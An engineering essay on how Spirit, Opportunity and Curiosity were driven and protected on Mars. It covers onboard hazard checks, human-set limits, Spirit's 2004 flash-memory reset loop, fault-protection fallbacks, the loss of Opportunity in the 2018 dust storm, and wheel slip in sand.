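In the first case, the directed part takes 25 minutes and the AutoNav part takes an hour, assuming a speed of 20 m an hour, roughly the middle of AutoNav's range. If the last 20 m were full of rocks, they alone would take two hours and the drive would run out of time, but the rover would already have covered the first 50 m. A rover that used AutoNav from the start on equally rocky ground would have travelled only 15 to 20 m by the end of the driving period.

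The drivers therefore began most long drives with the longest directed stretch they considered safe and switched to AutoNav for the rest. On Spirit's plain, the directed stretch was usually 40 to 50 m and never more than about 70 m, because the drivers could not reliably make out hazards beyond that. A slight rise could also hide a strip of terrain behind it. If the strip was no more than a metre wide, they judged it safe to cross based on the ground they could see. They treated any wider strip as an obstacle, which the rover had to avoid or cross with AutoNav.

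Planning the path on Earth saved the rover time on Mars but meant more work for its drivers. In the first few months, they often needed up to ten hours to prepare a drive of 20 to 40 m across Spirit's plain, because they had to find every obstacle and choose every turn themselves. Later they could prepare a drive of more than 100 m in two to four hours. An AutoNav drive took less preparation, but the rover's driving time was usually scarcer than preparation time on Earth.

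Because driving time was limited, the drivers were under steady pressure to switch off the predictive check. They could do so responsibly because they had studied the ground, and they switched it back on where their view ended. A faster computer would have removed much of this pressure, but not all of it, because people could often drive safely through areas that GESTALT rejected.

### When the rover could overrule its drivers

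In guarded driving, the rover could reject an arc its drivers had commanded but could not choose another, so a rejection could end the drive early. Leger and colleagues call guarded moves "more brittle" than AutoNav for this reason.

The drivers accepted this because no camera could see the ground directly under the front of the rover, where the robotic arm would later unfold. Engineers would not allow the arm to move without a picture of that ground, so the rover had to stop 0.5 to 3 m short of its final position, take a pair of images with the front Hazcams and then drive over the area it had just photographed.

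After a directed drive on firm ground, the drivers could plan this last move in advance. An AutoNav drive had an unpredictable end point, so a blind move afterward might have taken the rover into a rock. Using AutoNav for the last move would have avoided the rock but might have steered the rover away from the photographed ground. The drivers instead used a turn to a set heading followed by a guarded arc, which the rover would drive either exactly as commanded or not at all.

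Spirit blocked such an arc on sol 147 because of a rock. The drivers could not have known when they wrote the command that the rock would be in front of the rover. The rover had newer information about the few metres around it, and the guarded mode let that information override an instruction written hours earlier.

However, the predictive veto applied only where the drivers had enabled it. Guarded driving made up less than 2% of either rover's distance. In a directed drive with terrain checking off, the rover would have driven the same arc and relied on the tilt, suspension and motor limits to stop it once it touched the rock.

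### Keep-out zones and Spirit's drive on sol 436

In the Columbia Hills, which Spirit reached in June 2004, neither long directed drives nor AutoNav alone worked well. The rover slipped on the slopes, often by up to 50%, and obstacles stood close together. A directed drive could safely go only 3 to 10 m before the rover's position became so uncertain that it might hit a rock. Visual odometry solved the position problem, but running AutoNav as well took about twice as long, and the drivers rarely had time for that.

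Operators on Earth marked keep-out zones around the obstacles they could see in images. A separate sequence of commands ran in parallel with the drive and stopped the rover if its estimated position entered one of the zones. This required far less computation than analysing the terrain, because the rover only had to compare its position with a list of forbidden areas.

A keep-out zone protects only against obstacles that someone has noticed, and it depends on an accurate position estimate. Visual odometry sometimes failed to produce one, for example when the ground had too few features to track. Drivers could set how many such failures were allowed before the rover had to stop. On steep ground inside Endurance Crater, Opportunity's drivers also planned for visual odometry being wrong. They commanded the rover to take additional steps only if visual odometry showed that it had not yet reached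 its target, and they made sure that the drive would still be safe if that reading was wrong and the rover took all of those steps.

Spirit's drive on sol 436 combined most of these methods. The drivers studied mosaics and stereo images of the slope, simulated the drive on a three-dimensional model of the terrain, and placed the waypoints and keep-out zones by hand. The rover then drove

- 1.5 m in directed mode
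- 0.5 m in guarded mode
- 19 m with visual odometry, passing between the marked obstacles, with slip between 0 and 87%
- 10.5 m with AutoNav, into an area behind a ridge that the earlier images had not shown.

The drive ended at its planned timeout. In the 19 m stretch, people had identified the dangerous rocks, and the rover tracked its distance from them. Behind the ridge, where the drivers had no images, the rover had to find the hazards itself. The day before, the drivers had chosen the point in these roughly 31 m at which the onboard program would take over recognising obstacles.

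### Limits written for a particular place

The drivers also adjusted the reactive limits to the terrain. On sol 155, Spirit was climbing over a low hummock when its tilt exceeded 22 degrees and the software stopped it. The rover would not have tipped over until about 45 degrees, so the drivers raised the limit for the next sol's drive. The stop did show, however, that the ground was rougher than they had allowed for.

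Inside Endurance Crater, Opportunity's drivers used the same check very differently. They predicted the slope along each short drive and set the tilt limit only about one degree above the prediction. On such steep ground, they wanted the rover to stop as soon as the terrain differed from what they expected, long before it was in danger of tipping. The limit never tripped, which suggests their predictions were good. They could set the limit that low only because they had chosen the path and knew which slopes it crossed. If AutoNav had chosen the path, a limit that low would probably have stopped the rover constantly.

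Drivers wrote some limits for a single drive. Near the bottom of Endurance crater, Opportunity examined a boulder called Wopmay, which was slightly taller than the 60 cm gap between the ground and the rover's solar panels. As it drove away, the rover tried to climb a buried slab of rock and slid sideways along it. The drivers had put a test in the middle of the drive that would cancel the second half if the rover was not close enough to a waypoint, and this test stopped the drive. If the rover had kept sliding, its solar panels could have hit the boulder.

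GESTALT would have been a poor substitute for that test because it rated the shape of the ground and could not predict a sideways slide. The limit worked because the drivers knew where the boulder was and had considered what might happen if the rover strayed from its planned path. But they had to devise the limit in advance, specifically for that place.

### The suspension check of April 2004

On Opportunity's nearly rock-free plain, the main hazards were small craters and long, narrow depressions that were hard to see from a distance. The rover's suspension hardly moved while it drove over flat ground, so the engineers reasoned that a sudden change in the suspension angles would mean a wheel was dropping into a hole. The April 2004 software upgrade let the rover compare these angles with preset limits eight times a second and stop if one went out of range.

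Commands could check why the rover had stopped, so the drivers wrote a recovery sequence for this case. The rover backed up several metres and continued with AutoNav, which could detect depressions and steer around them. This let the rover drive fast and blind while the ground was flat, and switch to slow, careful driving once it had found a hole.

After leaving Endurance Crater, Opportunity usually started a drive with 30 to 60 m of blind driving under fairly loose suspension limits, because the drivers could see any large depressions over that distance. It then continued blind under stricter limits, over ground the drivers knew less well, and finally used AutoNav until its driving time ran out.

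The recovery procedure seems to conflict with the rule for motion errors, since Biesiadecki and Maimone list an excessive suspension angle among the errors that bar further motion until people have analysed them. Presumably the recovery sequence cleared the error before the rover backed up. The drivers had in effect done the analysis in advance, because they were confident that on that plain a tripped suspension limit meant a depression and that backing away was safe. On a steep slope covered with loose rocks, the same error could have had several causes, and backing up automatically might have made things worse.

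### Daily commands and yearly software

The flight software changed slowly compared with the daily commands. Spirit's drivers first saw a waypoint error on sol 120, in early May 2004, and it appeared again that summer on the slopes of the Columbia Hills, when Spirit made several wrong movements and slid away from its goal. The software that corrected the error became active in March 2005, ten months after the drivers first saw it.

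In the meantime, the drivers worked around such problems. By sol 154, the motor of Spirit's right front wheel was drawing more than twice as much current as the other wheel motors. Within about 50 sols, the drivers had worked out how to drive backwards on five wheels while dragging the sixth. The engineers later updated the flight software with a mode for dragging a disabled wheel, but the wheel had recovered by the time the update reached Mars. As of September 2005, neither rover had used the mode.

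The command sequences were fast, but they grew long and complex in the hills. A drive of 70 to 90 m across the plains had needed 70 to 120 commands. In the hills, a drive of 10 to 15 m needed 200 to 500, and the total could reach 4,000 once the rover had run all the subroutines. Some sequences contained as many as 50 conditional tests, although the designers had expected drivers to use such tests very sparingly and not to control the vehicle's major activities. Over the same period, the time available for planning a sol fell from 16 hours to between 6 and 8.

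People therefore wrote a growing part of the rover's protective logic within a working day. Biesiadecki and colleagues acknowledge that "writing a sequence is writing a program" and recommend better ways of reusing proven sequences to reduce human error. The drivers simulated their drives and built up a stock of tested subroutines, and the new software in March 2005 took over some of the work. Even so, a misplaced keep-out zone or a badly chosen threshold would not have undergone the months of testing that a change to the flight software required.

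The fixed part was mainly the division of authority, since only people could change the limits around AutoNav. They could change a limit overnight, or send commands that would change it partway through a drive at a point they had chosen in advance.

Code that compares readings with limits would be easy to place around a learned navigation policy, but the daily adjustment of those limits would be much harder to reproduce, because it relied on people who knew the terrain and, for the tightest limits, had chosen the path themselves. A vehicle without such a team would need one set of limits for every kind of ground it might meet. The 22-degree tilt limit that stopped Spirit on a hummock would have kept Opportunity from driving on the slopes of about 25 degrees inside Endurance Crater. A limit high enough for those slopes would have given much less warning of unexpected terrain on gentler ground.

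## Spirit's reset loop of January 2004 and the fallback to a safe state

Spirit and Opportunity could safely wait for help after a motion error only while their batteries stayed charged, their electronics stayed warm and their radio link worked. A separate set of programs and circuits, the system-level fault protection, maintained these conditions. On 21 January 2004, less than three weeks after Spirit landed, an error in the rover's file storage disabled part of that protection, and Spirit ran down its batteries while standing still in front of a rock.

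### Recharging, keeping warm and reaching Earth

Neilson (2005), in *Mars exploration rovers surface fault protection*, explains that the design started from the rovers' dependence on solar power. Each rover had to recharge its batteries during the day to survive the night. It also had to keep its temperature stable and start communication on its own, either with an orbiter or directly with Earth, without using more energy than it collected.

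These needs conflict because every transmission drains the batteries, while a sleeping rover saves energy but cannot receive commands. At night the rover switched off its computer and radio receiver but left on the mission clock and the battery charger board, a circuit that managed the batteries without the computer. Nobody on Earth could wake the rover in this state. It woke at preset times for radio sessions, and otherwise in the morning, when the current from the solar panels first reached 2 amps. It normally shut down again at about 15:30 local solar time.

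The rover had two radio systems. The UHF radio sent data to passing orbiters. The X-band radio reached Earth directly, through either a high-gain antenna, which the rover had to aim, or a slower low-gain antenna that needed no aiming.

Many spacecraft have a general "safe mode", in which they stop most activities, cut their power use and wait for instructions. On Spirit and Opportunity, safe mode was several responses to different failures. Reeves and Neilson's *The Mars Rover Spirit FLASH Anomaly* lists four that changed how the rover communicated, and JPL's *Six Things About Opportunity's Recovery Efforts* (2018) explains three of them in plain terms.

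| Response | What set it off | What the rover did |
|---|---|---|
| Low power | Too little charge in the batteries | Dropped its scheduled radio sessions, shut down and set up new sessions at 11:00 |
| X-band fault | A failed part in the X-band radio, or an antenna the rover could not aim | Ended the session and switched to slow data rates |
| Mission clock fault | A clock that had failed or lost the time | Restarted the clock from a stored value and used clues such as rising sunlight to estimate the time |
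| Uplink loss | No command from Earth for a preset period | Checked its radio equipment and tried other ways to communicate |

All four responses slowed the rover's rate for receiving commands to 7.8125 bits per second. In this configuration it sent back only 10 bits per second, so 500 characters of plain text would have taken nearly seven minutes. Signals that slow can get through on the low-gain antenna even when the rover cannot point at Earth. The responses also started radio sessions at distinctive times, which gave engineers a clue to what had gone wrong even when they received no readable data.

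### How deleted files used up the memory

Spirit stored its pictures and measurements as files in flash memory, which keeps its contents when the power is off. The file software, which came with a commercial operating system, deleted a file by changing the first letter of its name to a special code and freeing its space in flash. But the software also used the computer's working memory to hold a map of every directory, and the deleted file's entry stayed in that map.

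The size of the map therefore depended on the largest number of files each directory had ever held. A directory that had once held 1,000 files and now held 10 still needed room for about 1,000 entries. Spirit also carried many obsolete files and directories from the software it had launched with.

Two wrong settings made this flaw dangerous. The file software started with 256 KB of working memory for its map, and engineers should have confined it to a fixed area. Instead, the settings let it take more of the computer's free memory, 256 KB at a time, without limit. The computer normally had a little over 4 MB free, enough for about 16 of these blocks.

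The other wrong setting was in the program that handed out memory. When no memory was left, it should have refused the request, so that only that one file operation failed. Instead, it suspended the task that made the request and reported no error.

Tasks on the rover were never supposed to be suspended, and a health monitor checked continuously for suspended tasks and reset the computer when it found one. A reset can fix many software faults because it clears the working memory, but Spirit's start-up procedure read the flash memory, rebuilt the same oversized map and used up the same space. The next attempt to create a file suspended a task again, and the monitor forced another reset.

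NASA's *MER Spirit Flash Memory Anomaly* (2004), the agency's official lesson, gives the incorrect settings as the cause. Reeves and Neilson call the handling of deleted files the root cause and say the settings made its effects worse. The settings arguably mattered more for the rover's safety, because with the right ones Spirit would probably have failed to save some data but kept running.

### Three confusing days

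The first reset came during a routine test of a motor that moved a mirror in one of the instruments. The test recorded the motor's movements in many new files. At about 9:16 a.m. on sol 18, Spirit's signal stopped 14 minutes early. The team blamed bad weather at the ground station in Canberra.

Two hours later, a calibration of the antenna motors created more files of the same kind and caused a second reset. A third followed that afternoon when the software tried to write a summary of its stored data for an orbiter. In between, Spirit twice sent a "beep", a short signal without data, exactly when the team expected it. The rover did not create a summary file for a beep, so it could send one without running out of memory. It seemed to the engineers that the rover could receive their signals and reply but was not sending any data.

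On sol 19, Spirit responded to a command sent at 7.8125 bits per second, so one of the four responses must have run since the previous afternoon. None of them seemed to fit, though. The last data had shown no power problem. The clock was evidently right, because an overnight session had started on time. The timer for uplink loss had not yet run out. An X-band fault should not have affected the UHF radio, which had also stopped delivering data. Repeated resets could explain the silence on both radios, but a reset alone did not change the data rate.

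Resets had set off an X-band fault. After an unexpected reset, the software no longer had the high-gain antenna's pointing direction. When the next scheduled session began, the rover could not aim the antenna, and the X-band response switched the rover to the slow data rates. The response worked as designed, but it hid the original fault.

By then, Spirit was probably already in a continuous loop. After a severe error during start-up, the software waited before resetting the computer. The delay was 15 minutes after each of the first two errors and an hour after the third, and then the pattern repeated. The designers had added these delays to give people on Earth time to intervene, and the rover could still receive commands and hold radio sessions during them.

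The pattern repeats every 90 minutes. A 30-minute radio session started at a random moment would have had a one-in-three chance of finishing, because it had to start in the first half of the one-hour delay. Resets cut several of Spirit's sessions short, and at least one interrupted a set of commands as it arrived. On sol 20, one session happened to fall entirely within an hour-long delay. Its data showed that the computer had restarted many times, which explained most of the strange behaviour. If the computer had reset immediately after each error, the team would have had little chance of sending a command or receiving a full report.

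The start-up procedure also alternated between stored copies of the flight software, in case one was damaged. This helped the engineers rule out a damaged program, but it did not break the loop because every copy used the same flash memory. The transmissions contained no stored data, which pointed the engineers toward the flash.

### A shutdown with no time limit

The data from sol 20 also showed that Spirit was warmer and its batteries lower than they should have been. It had apparently stayed on all night. The team commanded a shutdown that afternoon, and the signal ended at the expected time. Fifty minutes later they commanded a beep, hoping for no reply. Spirit sent the beep, so it was still on.

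The shutdown procedure had stalled waiting for a lock (a semaphore), which programs use so that only one of them can change a shared resource at a time. On Spirit, the task that ran out of memory held the file system's lock when the software suspended it, and a suspended task cannot release a lock. The shutdown procedure needed the same lock to bring the flash memory to rest before cutting the power. Its wait had no time limit, so it continued until the next reset, after which another suspended task held the lock.

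The same lock blocked the task that read stored files for transmission and the task that passed new data to the radio. The radio therefore kept repeating whatever was left in its buffer, which is why Spirit had sent the same packet over and over earlier on sol 20.

A fallback should wait for the flash memory only for a set time before it cuts the power. Cutting the power in the middle of a write can damage a file, but that loses only some data, whereas a rover that stays on overnight can use up the energy it needs to survive. Spirit's delayed resets already worked this way, because they gave people on Earth a chance to act and went ahead if no one did.

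The team tried to cancel the night's UHF sessions to save energy, but Earth had already set below the Martian horizon. They then had the orbiters switch off the beacons that would have prompted Spirit to transmit.

During the night, the software detected that the batteries were low and ran the low-power response. This response tried to turn the rover off with the same shutdown procedure, which got stuck on the same lock. Spirit's daily schedule and its low-power check could each trigger a shutdown, but both used this one procedure, which depended on the part that had failed.

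Some time between 4:28 and 6:15 in the morning, Spirit's battery charger board disconnected the batteries from the rover's electronics, and the computer finally shut off. The board's circuits did not need the file system or any decision by the flight software. The mission clock was wired directly to the batteries, so Spirit kept the correct time. At 8:57 the Sun was high enough to wake the rover.

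### Crippled mode

The battery board had saved the remaining charge, but it could not repair the start-up procedure, so without intervention Spirit would have woken into the same loop. The team now had evidence that the trouble lay in the flash memory or the software that used it, and they could command the rover to start without using the flash memory, which JPL called "crippled mode".

Hardware processed the command without relying on the flight software and set a few bits in a register, a small piece of memory that the flight software checked as it started. If those bits were set, the software did not use the flash and instead created an empty file system in working memory. This had the same name, so the other programs could use it without any changes. The substitute was much smaller and lost its contents when the power went off, but because it was empty it needed only a small map, so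 start-up could finish.

On the morning of sol 21, the team sent the command repeatedly for more than two and a half hours. At 11:00 they received a signal during the time reserved for the low-power response, which showed that the batteries had run down overnight. They commanded a reset soon after, and the rover sent data confirming what the battery board had done. At 12:20 they ordered Spirit to shut down for 24 hours. They then asked for two beeps and received neither. Opportunity was due to land within 12 hours.

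Crippled mode did not depend on the file system, but it still needed a working receiver, enough sunlight and a flight program that could start. The register lost its contents whenever the rover turned off, so the team had to send the command again every morning. For most of the recovery, Spirit was awake and reachable for only about six and a half hours a sol.

On sol 27, the engineers deleted many obsolete files and their directories, and Spirit started normally. The repeated resets had damaged some of the data, so they decided to erase the flash completely. They could not yet rule out a hardware fault, so on sol 32 they copied the flight software into working memory as a backup, erased the flash a small piece at a time and checked both stored copies of the software after every step. Science resumed the next sol.

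The idea for crippled mode came from the Pathfinder mission of 1997. Reeves and Neilson write that without crippled mode, the Spirit mission might have been lost. They conclude that designers should include commands for failures nobody has imagined, as well as responses to the ones they expect. None of the four fault responses had been written for a file system that used up the computer's memory. Two general measures helped, one that cut the power and one that bypassed a large part of the software. Neither required the rover to diagnose the fault.

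### Why testing missed it

The team had three years to take the rovers from concept to launch and accepted that it could not finish every low-priority task. Some of the software developers knew that the file software could claim extra memory. They chose provisional settings and planned to measure its memory use during testing before fixing the final values. They never completed the measurements, and no test produced an error that would have forced them to revisit the settings.

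JPL's rule against allocating memory after start-up would have prevented the problem. JPL enforced the rule for its own code but not for the commercial file software, which no developer was assigned to review.

The operational rehearsals created fewer files, and fewer kinds of file, than the real mission. The test computer also started with fewer files, because the team had not reproduced every manoeuvre and radio session of the flight to Mars. Reeves and Neilson think that only a rehearsal of more than 11 sols would have exposed the fault, and the schedule had no room for one. Engineers later found that data from one rehearsal showed free memory shrinking, but nobody had analysed those figures at the time. Spirit had sent similar figures on its way to Mars, but in a format that the normal analysis tools did not read, and only a few people knew they existed.

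A fault that builds up over weeks is hard to find with short tests, even many of them. Spirit's memory fault depended on everything the rover had stored since launch. GESTALT was easier to test because its rating of a patch of ground depended on the images in its current map, so the team could test it one scene at a time.

If a learned navigation policy shares a computer with its safety checks, a check on proposed motions covers where the vehicle goes but not how much memory the policy uses, which locks it holds or how long it keeps the processor awake. On Spirit, a harmless movement of a small mirror disabled the shutdown procedure. Protecting the fallback from such side effects requires limits on shared resources, or separate hardware, in addition to limits on motion.

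### The repairs of April 2004

The software update of April 2004, which also corrected GESTALT's step test, changed the fallback. The shutdown procedure waited only a limited time for the flash memory. If it could not finish, a hardware alarm clock switched the electronics off and on again, and if this happened at night, the rover stayed off until sunrise. After several resets in a row, the rover entered crippled mode automatically. Engineers could also make that mode permanent by setting a bit that survived a loss of power. A new step at start-up removed the entries for deleted files before the software built its map.

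The team left one of the original settings uncorrected, so the file software could still take free memory without limit. Capping it would have been easy, but the developers did not know how the software would behave once it reached the cap. Testing this in every operating mode would have delayed the update on a vehicle with a limited life. Instead, they relied on people on Earth to stop all science and engineering activities if free memory fell to 800 KB. The team also cut the time for deleting files already received on Earth from 48 hours to 24.

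The mission could tolerate stopping a rover for days because its planners had allowed for it. According to NASA's *The Mission Operational Design Should Allow for "Down Days"* (2004), they assumed from early in the design that each rover would be out of action every third day on average. Matijevic and Dewell (2006) report in *Anomaly Recovery and the Mars Exploration Rovers* that each rover spent only about 30 of its first 700 sols, or less than 5%, recovering from anomalies. The flash memory fault would account for about half of Spirit's recovery time. Operators who count every stop as a failure would be under more pressure to loosen their vehicle's limits.

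### Curiosity's sol 200

Nine years later, a similar fault occurred on Curiosity, the larger rover that landed in August 2012. Its nuclear generator supplies about 100 watts continuously, so the rover does not depend on sunlight. Curiosity often needs more power than that while it works, and it draws the difference from batteries, which it recharges several times a day with its computer off.

On 27 February 2013, Curiosity's computer stayed on when it should have gone to sleep. Errors in the flash memory had caused several software tasks to hang, so the shutdown could not finish. JPL's *Computer Swap on Curiosity Rover* (2013) reports that the rover kept all its scheduled radio sessions but sent only its current status and none of its stored data. Spirit had also failed to go to sleep and had sent no stored data, but it had missed or cut short many of its sessions.

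Curiosity had watchdog timers to guard against this kind of failure. Each timer counts down, and working software resets it before it reaches zero. If the software freezes, the timer runs out and restarts the computer. On sol 200, some tasks had frozen, but others were still running and kept resetting the timers, so the timers did not detect the failure. The computer could no longer turn itself off, and staying on would have drained the rover's battery within three to six days.

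Curiosity carries two main computers, which gave its team an option that Spirit's team had lacked. Within 16 hours of the first error, engineers sent a command that bypassed the flight software and switched control to the backup. The rover entered safe mode, as they expected, and JPL's *Curiosity Rover's Recovery Moving Forward* gives 2 March as the date it came out. Five weeks later, Mars passed behind the Sun as seen from Earth, and nobody could command the rover for 25 sols. A rover cannot wait that long for human help with a fault that drains its batteries in less than a week.

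Kaufman (2013) reported in *Mars Rover Curiosity Has First Big Malfunction* that the project manager at first suspected a cosmic ray. Investigators traced the errors to a single chip in the flash memory and found that software mistakes had made the effects worse. The backup computer did not depend on the broken chip, but it used the same software and type of memory, so it could have failed in the same way if one of its own chips had gone bad.

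Engineers restored the first computer with half of its flash memory. They also added a watchdog that limits the total time a computer can stay on. Other software cannot keep postponing this limit by signaling that it is still running. Spirit's alarm clock had served much the same purpose since April 2004. After a later failure made one computer's main flash memory unusable, engineers moved its file systems to a chip with 1.5% of the capacity, as *R-Hope* describes.

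### Opportunity and the dust storm of 2018

Opportunity's fallback had worked in 2007, when the rover survived a global dust storm by doing very little for two weeks. It was out of contact with Earth for some of that time. In June 2018 a much thicker storm moved over the rover.

Scientists measure dust in the atmosphere by its optical depth, τ. The share of direct sunlight that reaches the ground is e^(−τ), so about 61% gets through at 0.5, the usual value for Opportunity's site. On 10 June the rover measured 10.8, which lets through about one part in 49,000. Some scattered light still reached the solar panels, but their daily output had dropped from about 645 watt-hours at the start of the month to 22. Rayl (2018) gives these figures in *The Mars Exploration Rovers Update Special Report* and notes that the rover needed almost 100 watt-hours more than the panels were producing to survive.

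*MER Opportunity dust-storm recovery operations and implications for future Mars surface missions* (Nelson, Sridhar and colleagues, 2020) reports that the team cut Opportunity's power use to save battery charge before losing contact. They heard nothing after 10 June and assumed that the low-power response had put the rover to sleep until there was enough sunlight to recharge, which JPL expected once τ fell below 2.

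A thermal simulation predicted that Spirit would stay above its minimum permitted temperature of −40 °C even with a dead battery. The rover's last reading was −29 °C, and summer was approaching. Dust in the air evens out the temperature, and eight small radioactive heaters inside the body each gave off about a watt without using electricity. The fallback therefore did not need the solar panels to keep the rover warm enough, but it did need them for recharging and communication.

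The clock was the weak point, although Spirit's kept running in 2004 because the battery board had cut off the electronics early enough. Engineers told Rayl (2019, *The Mars Exploration Rovers Update*) that Opportunity's clock would have stopped if the batteries fell below 16 volts. Once the batteries had some charge again, the clock would have restarted from a stored time that was almost certainly wrong, and the rover might then have slept during the day and stayed awake at night.

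The stuck heater on Opportunity's arm made such a mistake serious. The rover went into a deep sleep at night to keep the heater from draining the batteries. If the rover slept at the wrong hours, the heater could use up the energy the solar panels had collected. John Callas, the project manager, also pointed out that the rover might wake, lose power within minutes and go back to sleep before its fault protection had time to run. It could then never reach the step of trying its backup transmitter.

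Space War's *Opportunitys Science Team Remains Vigilant* describes how the team listened at the times set by the different fault responses and, in case of a clock fault, over a wider range of hours. In late January 2019, the team began commanding the rover to use its backup transmitter. From 2 February they sent commands to reset its clock, without knowing whether it could receive them, according to Science News' *After 15 years on Mars, it's the end of the road*. JPL's *NASA's Opportunity Rover Mission on Mars Comes to End* (2019) reports more than a thousand attempts to restore contact, the last on 12 February.

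Nobody knows exactly what ended the mission. Jennifer Herman, who led the power team, blamed the Martian environment rather than a broken part or a mistake in the commands (Rayl, 2019, *The Mars Exploration Rovers Update Special Report*). The energy figures make that likely, but a failed component in a 15-year-old rover would have produced the same silence. Either way, every electronic part of the fallback needed a minimum amount of energy, and for weeks the panels could not supply it. A bounded wait and independent hardware cannot help a vehicle that uses more energy in its safest state than it can collect.

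Spirit had been lost in a similar way in 2010. It was stuck in sand and could not tilt its panels toward the low winter Sun. It sent its last message on 22 March, then went into hibernation and never resumed operation. The same stop would have been harmless on another slope or in another season, so whether a rover could survive in its fallback state depended partly on where it had driven beforehand.

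## Sand and slip: hazards the onboard check could not see

GESTALT rated ground by its shape, and the sand that trapped both rovers had a fairly harmless shape. Its tests relied entirely on surface points measured by the stereo cameras, which don't show how much weight the ground will bear or how well a wheel will grip it. A level sheet of loose sand therefore scored at least as well as level rock. Maimone, Cheng and Matthies write in *Two Years of Visual Odometry on the Mars Exploration Rovers* that the rovers had no onboard means of detecting such "non-geometric" hazards.

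Traction usually limited where the rovers could go long before the risk of tipping did. Both drove on rock slopes of about 30 degrees without tipping over. But on sol 56, when Opportunity first tried to leave Eagle Crater, its landing site, it came to a standstill on loose soil sloping only 17 degrees. Leger and colleagues report that sandy slopes of as little as 10 degrees could stop Spirit completely. Both slopes were within GESTALT's usual tilt limit of 20 degrees.

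Slip is the share of commanded wheel travel that produces no forward motion. If the wheels turn far enough to cover a distance d and the slip is s, the rover advances by

d × (1 − s)

To advance 10 m, the wheels must drive 20 m at 50% slip, 100 m at 90% and 1,000 m at 99%. Slip can exceed 100%. On sol 206, Spirit tried to climb a slope of more than 25 degrees and reached 125%, sliding back 25 cm for every metre its wheels drove uphill.

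### Larry's Lookout

On sol 399, Spirit was climbing towards a high point called Larry's Lookout when it reached 100% slip on a 16-degree slope. A few metres farther on, it slipped only 20% on a steeper slope of 19 degrees. Biesiadecki and colleagues could see no difference between the two surfaces. Leger and colleagues, probably describing the same climb, report 95% slip on 16 degrees and 15 to 20% on 19 degrees, at places 30 m apart. They also found no visible warning in high-resolution colour images of the ground where the rover had slipped.

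A stricter tilt limit would not have helped, because any limit low enough to exclude the 16-degree slope would also have excluded the 19-degree slope that Spirit could climb. Unlike GESTALT, people could usually tell a sandy slope from a rocky one, but they could not see which of these two slopes Spirit could climb. A classifier trained to recognise soft ground by its appearance would have had the same difficulty.

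Tests on Earth helped only with uniform ground. Engineers had driven a test rover over a tilted bed of sand and tabulated how much it slipped on different slopes. The tables worked well on the pure sand of Eagle Crater, but they did not cover mixtures of rock and sand or most diagonal routes across a slope. In some terrain in the Columbia Hills, slip jumped between 15% and 60% from one 60 cm step to the next.

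### How the rover measured its own movement

Nobody could predict slip reliably, so the rover had to measure it. Counting wheel turns was not enough, because a wheel spinning in sand turns as often as one that grips. Visual odometry provided a second measurement of the rover's motion, using images from its cameras.

The rover took a pair of images with its mast cameras, and the software picked out small features that were easy to find again, such as the corners of stones. It located each feature in three dimensions by stereo, as GESTALT did. The rover then drove a short step and took another pair. Using the wheel count as a first guess, the software searched for the same features and calculated their new positions.

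If a feature was at P before the step and at Q after it, both measured from the rover, then

Q = R × P + T + e

R is a rotation, T is a shift and e is the measurement error. The ground has not moved, so one R and one T should fit all the features, and together they give the rover's motion. To remove false matches, the software repeatedly calculated a motion from about six features chosen at random and counted how many of the others fit it. It kept the motion that fit the most features, discarded the rest and made a final estimate that gave more weight to precisely located features. On average, it tracked 73 features per step on Spirit and 87 on Opportunity.

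One cycle took nearly three minutes. Taking the images could use tens of seconds, and preparing them for possible transmission to Earth took tens more. The calculation then ran on a slow computer shared with dozens of other tasks. The rovers had to take as few images as possible, so their software had to find features that had moved a long way between images. This search took longer than it does on many Earth robots, which take images so often that features barely move. Successive images also had to overlap by at least 60%, which limited each step to about 60 or 75 cm.

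Opportunity's drives inside Endurance Crater from sol 188 to sol 191 show how much visual odometry could matter as a second measurement of position. The rover drove 8.1 m backwards, up and across a slope of 15 to 19 degrees, then 9.4 m forwards and down. After these 17.5 m, the positions given by the wheel count and visual odometry were 5 m apart. Maimone and colleagues put the error at over 28% of the distance, nearly three times what the mission's requirements allowed. Maimone, Cheng and Matthies give the true distance as 19 m and say that the wheel count fell 1.6 m short of it, so 17.5 m is probably the wheel count's figure. The rover had slid sideways and downhill, which could not be measured by counting wheel turns.

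Visual odometry produced a result in 97% of attempts on Spirit and 95% on Opportunity. When it failed, the software kept the estimate based on wheel rotations. This default was optimistic because it assumed, without visual evidence, that the rover had moved as commanded, so the drivers' limit on visual odometry failures mattered.

### A jammed wheel and a limit on slip

At first, the drivers used visual odometry to locate the rover. After an accident on Spirit's sol 339 (Leger and colleagues date it to sol 343), they started using it to decide whether the rover should keep driving. Spirit was driving diagonally up a sandy slope when its right rear wheel dug in and scooped up a buried, potato-sized rock. The rock jammed between the inside of the wheel and the housing of its steering motor, and the wheel stalled.

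Engineers at JPL built a copy of the slope and spent five sols testing ways to get the rock out. They found that the wheel could safely turn about a sixth of a revolution in either direction, enough for the rover to back up 12 cm or turn 7 degrees to the left. The rover alternated these two movements and gradually climbed out of its hole until the rock fell out. The episode took about a week.

From then on, the drivers had Spirit check its progress every metre or so on slippery ground and stop if the slip was too high. On sol 454, among similar sand and rocks, the rover measured more than 90% slip and ended its drive. Its wheels had sunk by nearly their radius of 12.5 cm, and images showed several rocks about to fall into them. The drivers had Spirit retreat and found another way up the hill. The rover reached the summit on sol 582.

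On sol 339, the motor stalled only after the rock had wedged in the wheel, whereas the slip check on sol 454 responded to the digging that comes before such a jam. Biesiadecki and colleagues cite the two events as an example of how quickly people can adapt, since a single accident taught the drivers what to look for. The onboard software stopped the drive on sol 454 because people had given it a new condition to test, not because it had learned anything.

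Choosing the limit took some trial and error. Early tests on Spirit used 40%, which stopped the rover too often because slip of that size was common on the hills and did not usually mean the rover was in trouble. On Spirit's sol 436 drive between marked obstacles, slip averaged only 18% but peaked high enough that a 40% limit applied to each step would have ended a successful drive. The team raised the limit so that the rover stopped quickly when slip approached 100%. Leger and colleagues describe a usual limit of around 50% for drives on one ridge, so the setting seems to have varied with the terrain and the type of check.

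### Opportunity's sol 446

Opportunity's drivers had less reason to worry about slip. In the four months after leaving Endurance Crater, the rover crossed an almost level plain and drove more than 100 m on each of 15 sols. Low ripples of windblown sand covered the plain, and the rover had driven over countless ripples without difficulty. *Driving Opportunity at Meridiani Planum* explains that the plains near the landing site often had too few features for visual odometry to track. Using it at every step would also have been too slow for such distances.

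On 26 April 2005, sol 446, Opportunity's drivers commanded the rover to travel 90 m. Steve Squyres, the mission's lead scientist, told Space.com in *A Mars Rover's Great Escape* that it was a blind drive, which the team used only on ground it considered "very benign". The rover was driving backwards, as it often did to spread its wheel lubricant evenly. According to JPL's *Opportunity's Sol 446 Position, with Relative Heights*, it had covered nearly 40 m when its wheels began to slip on a ripple about a third of a metre tall and 2.5 m wide.

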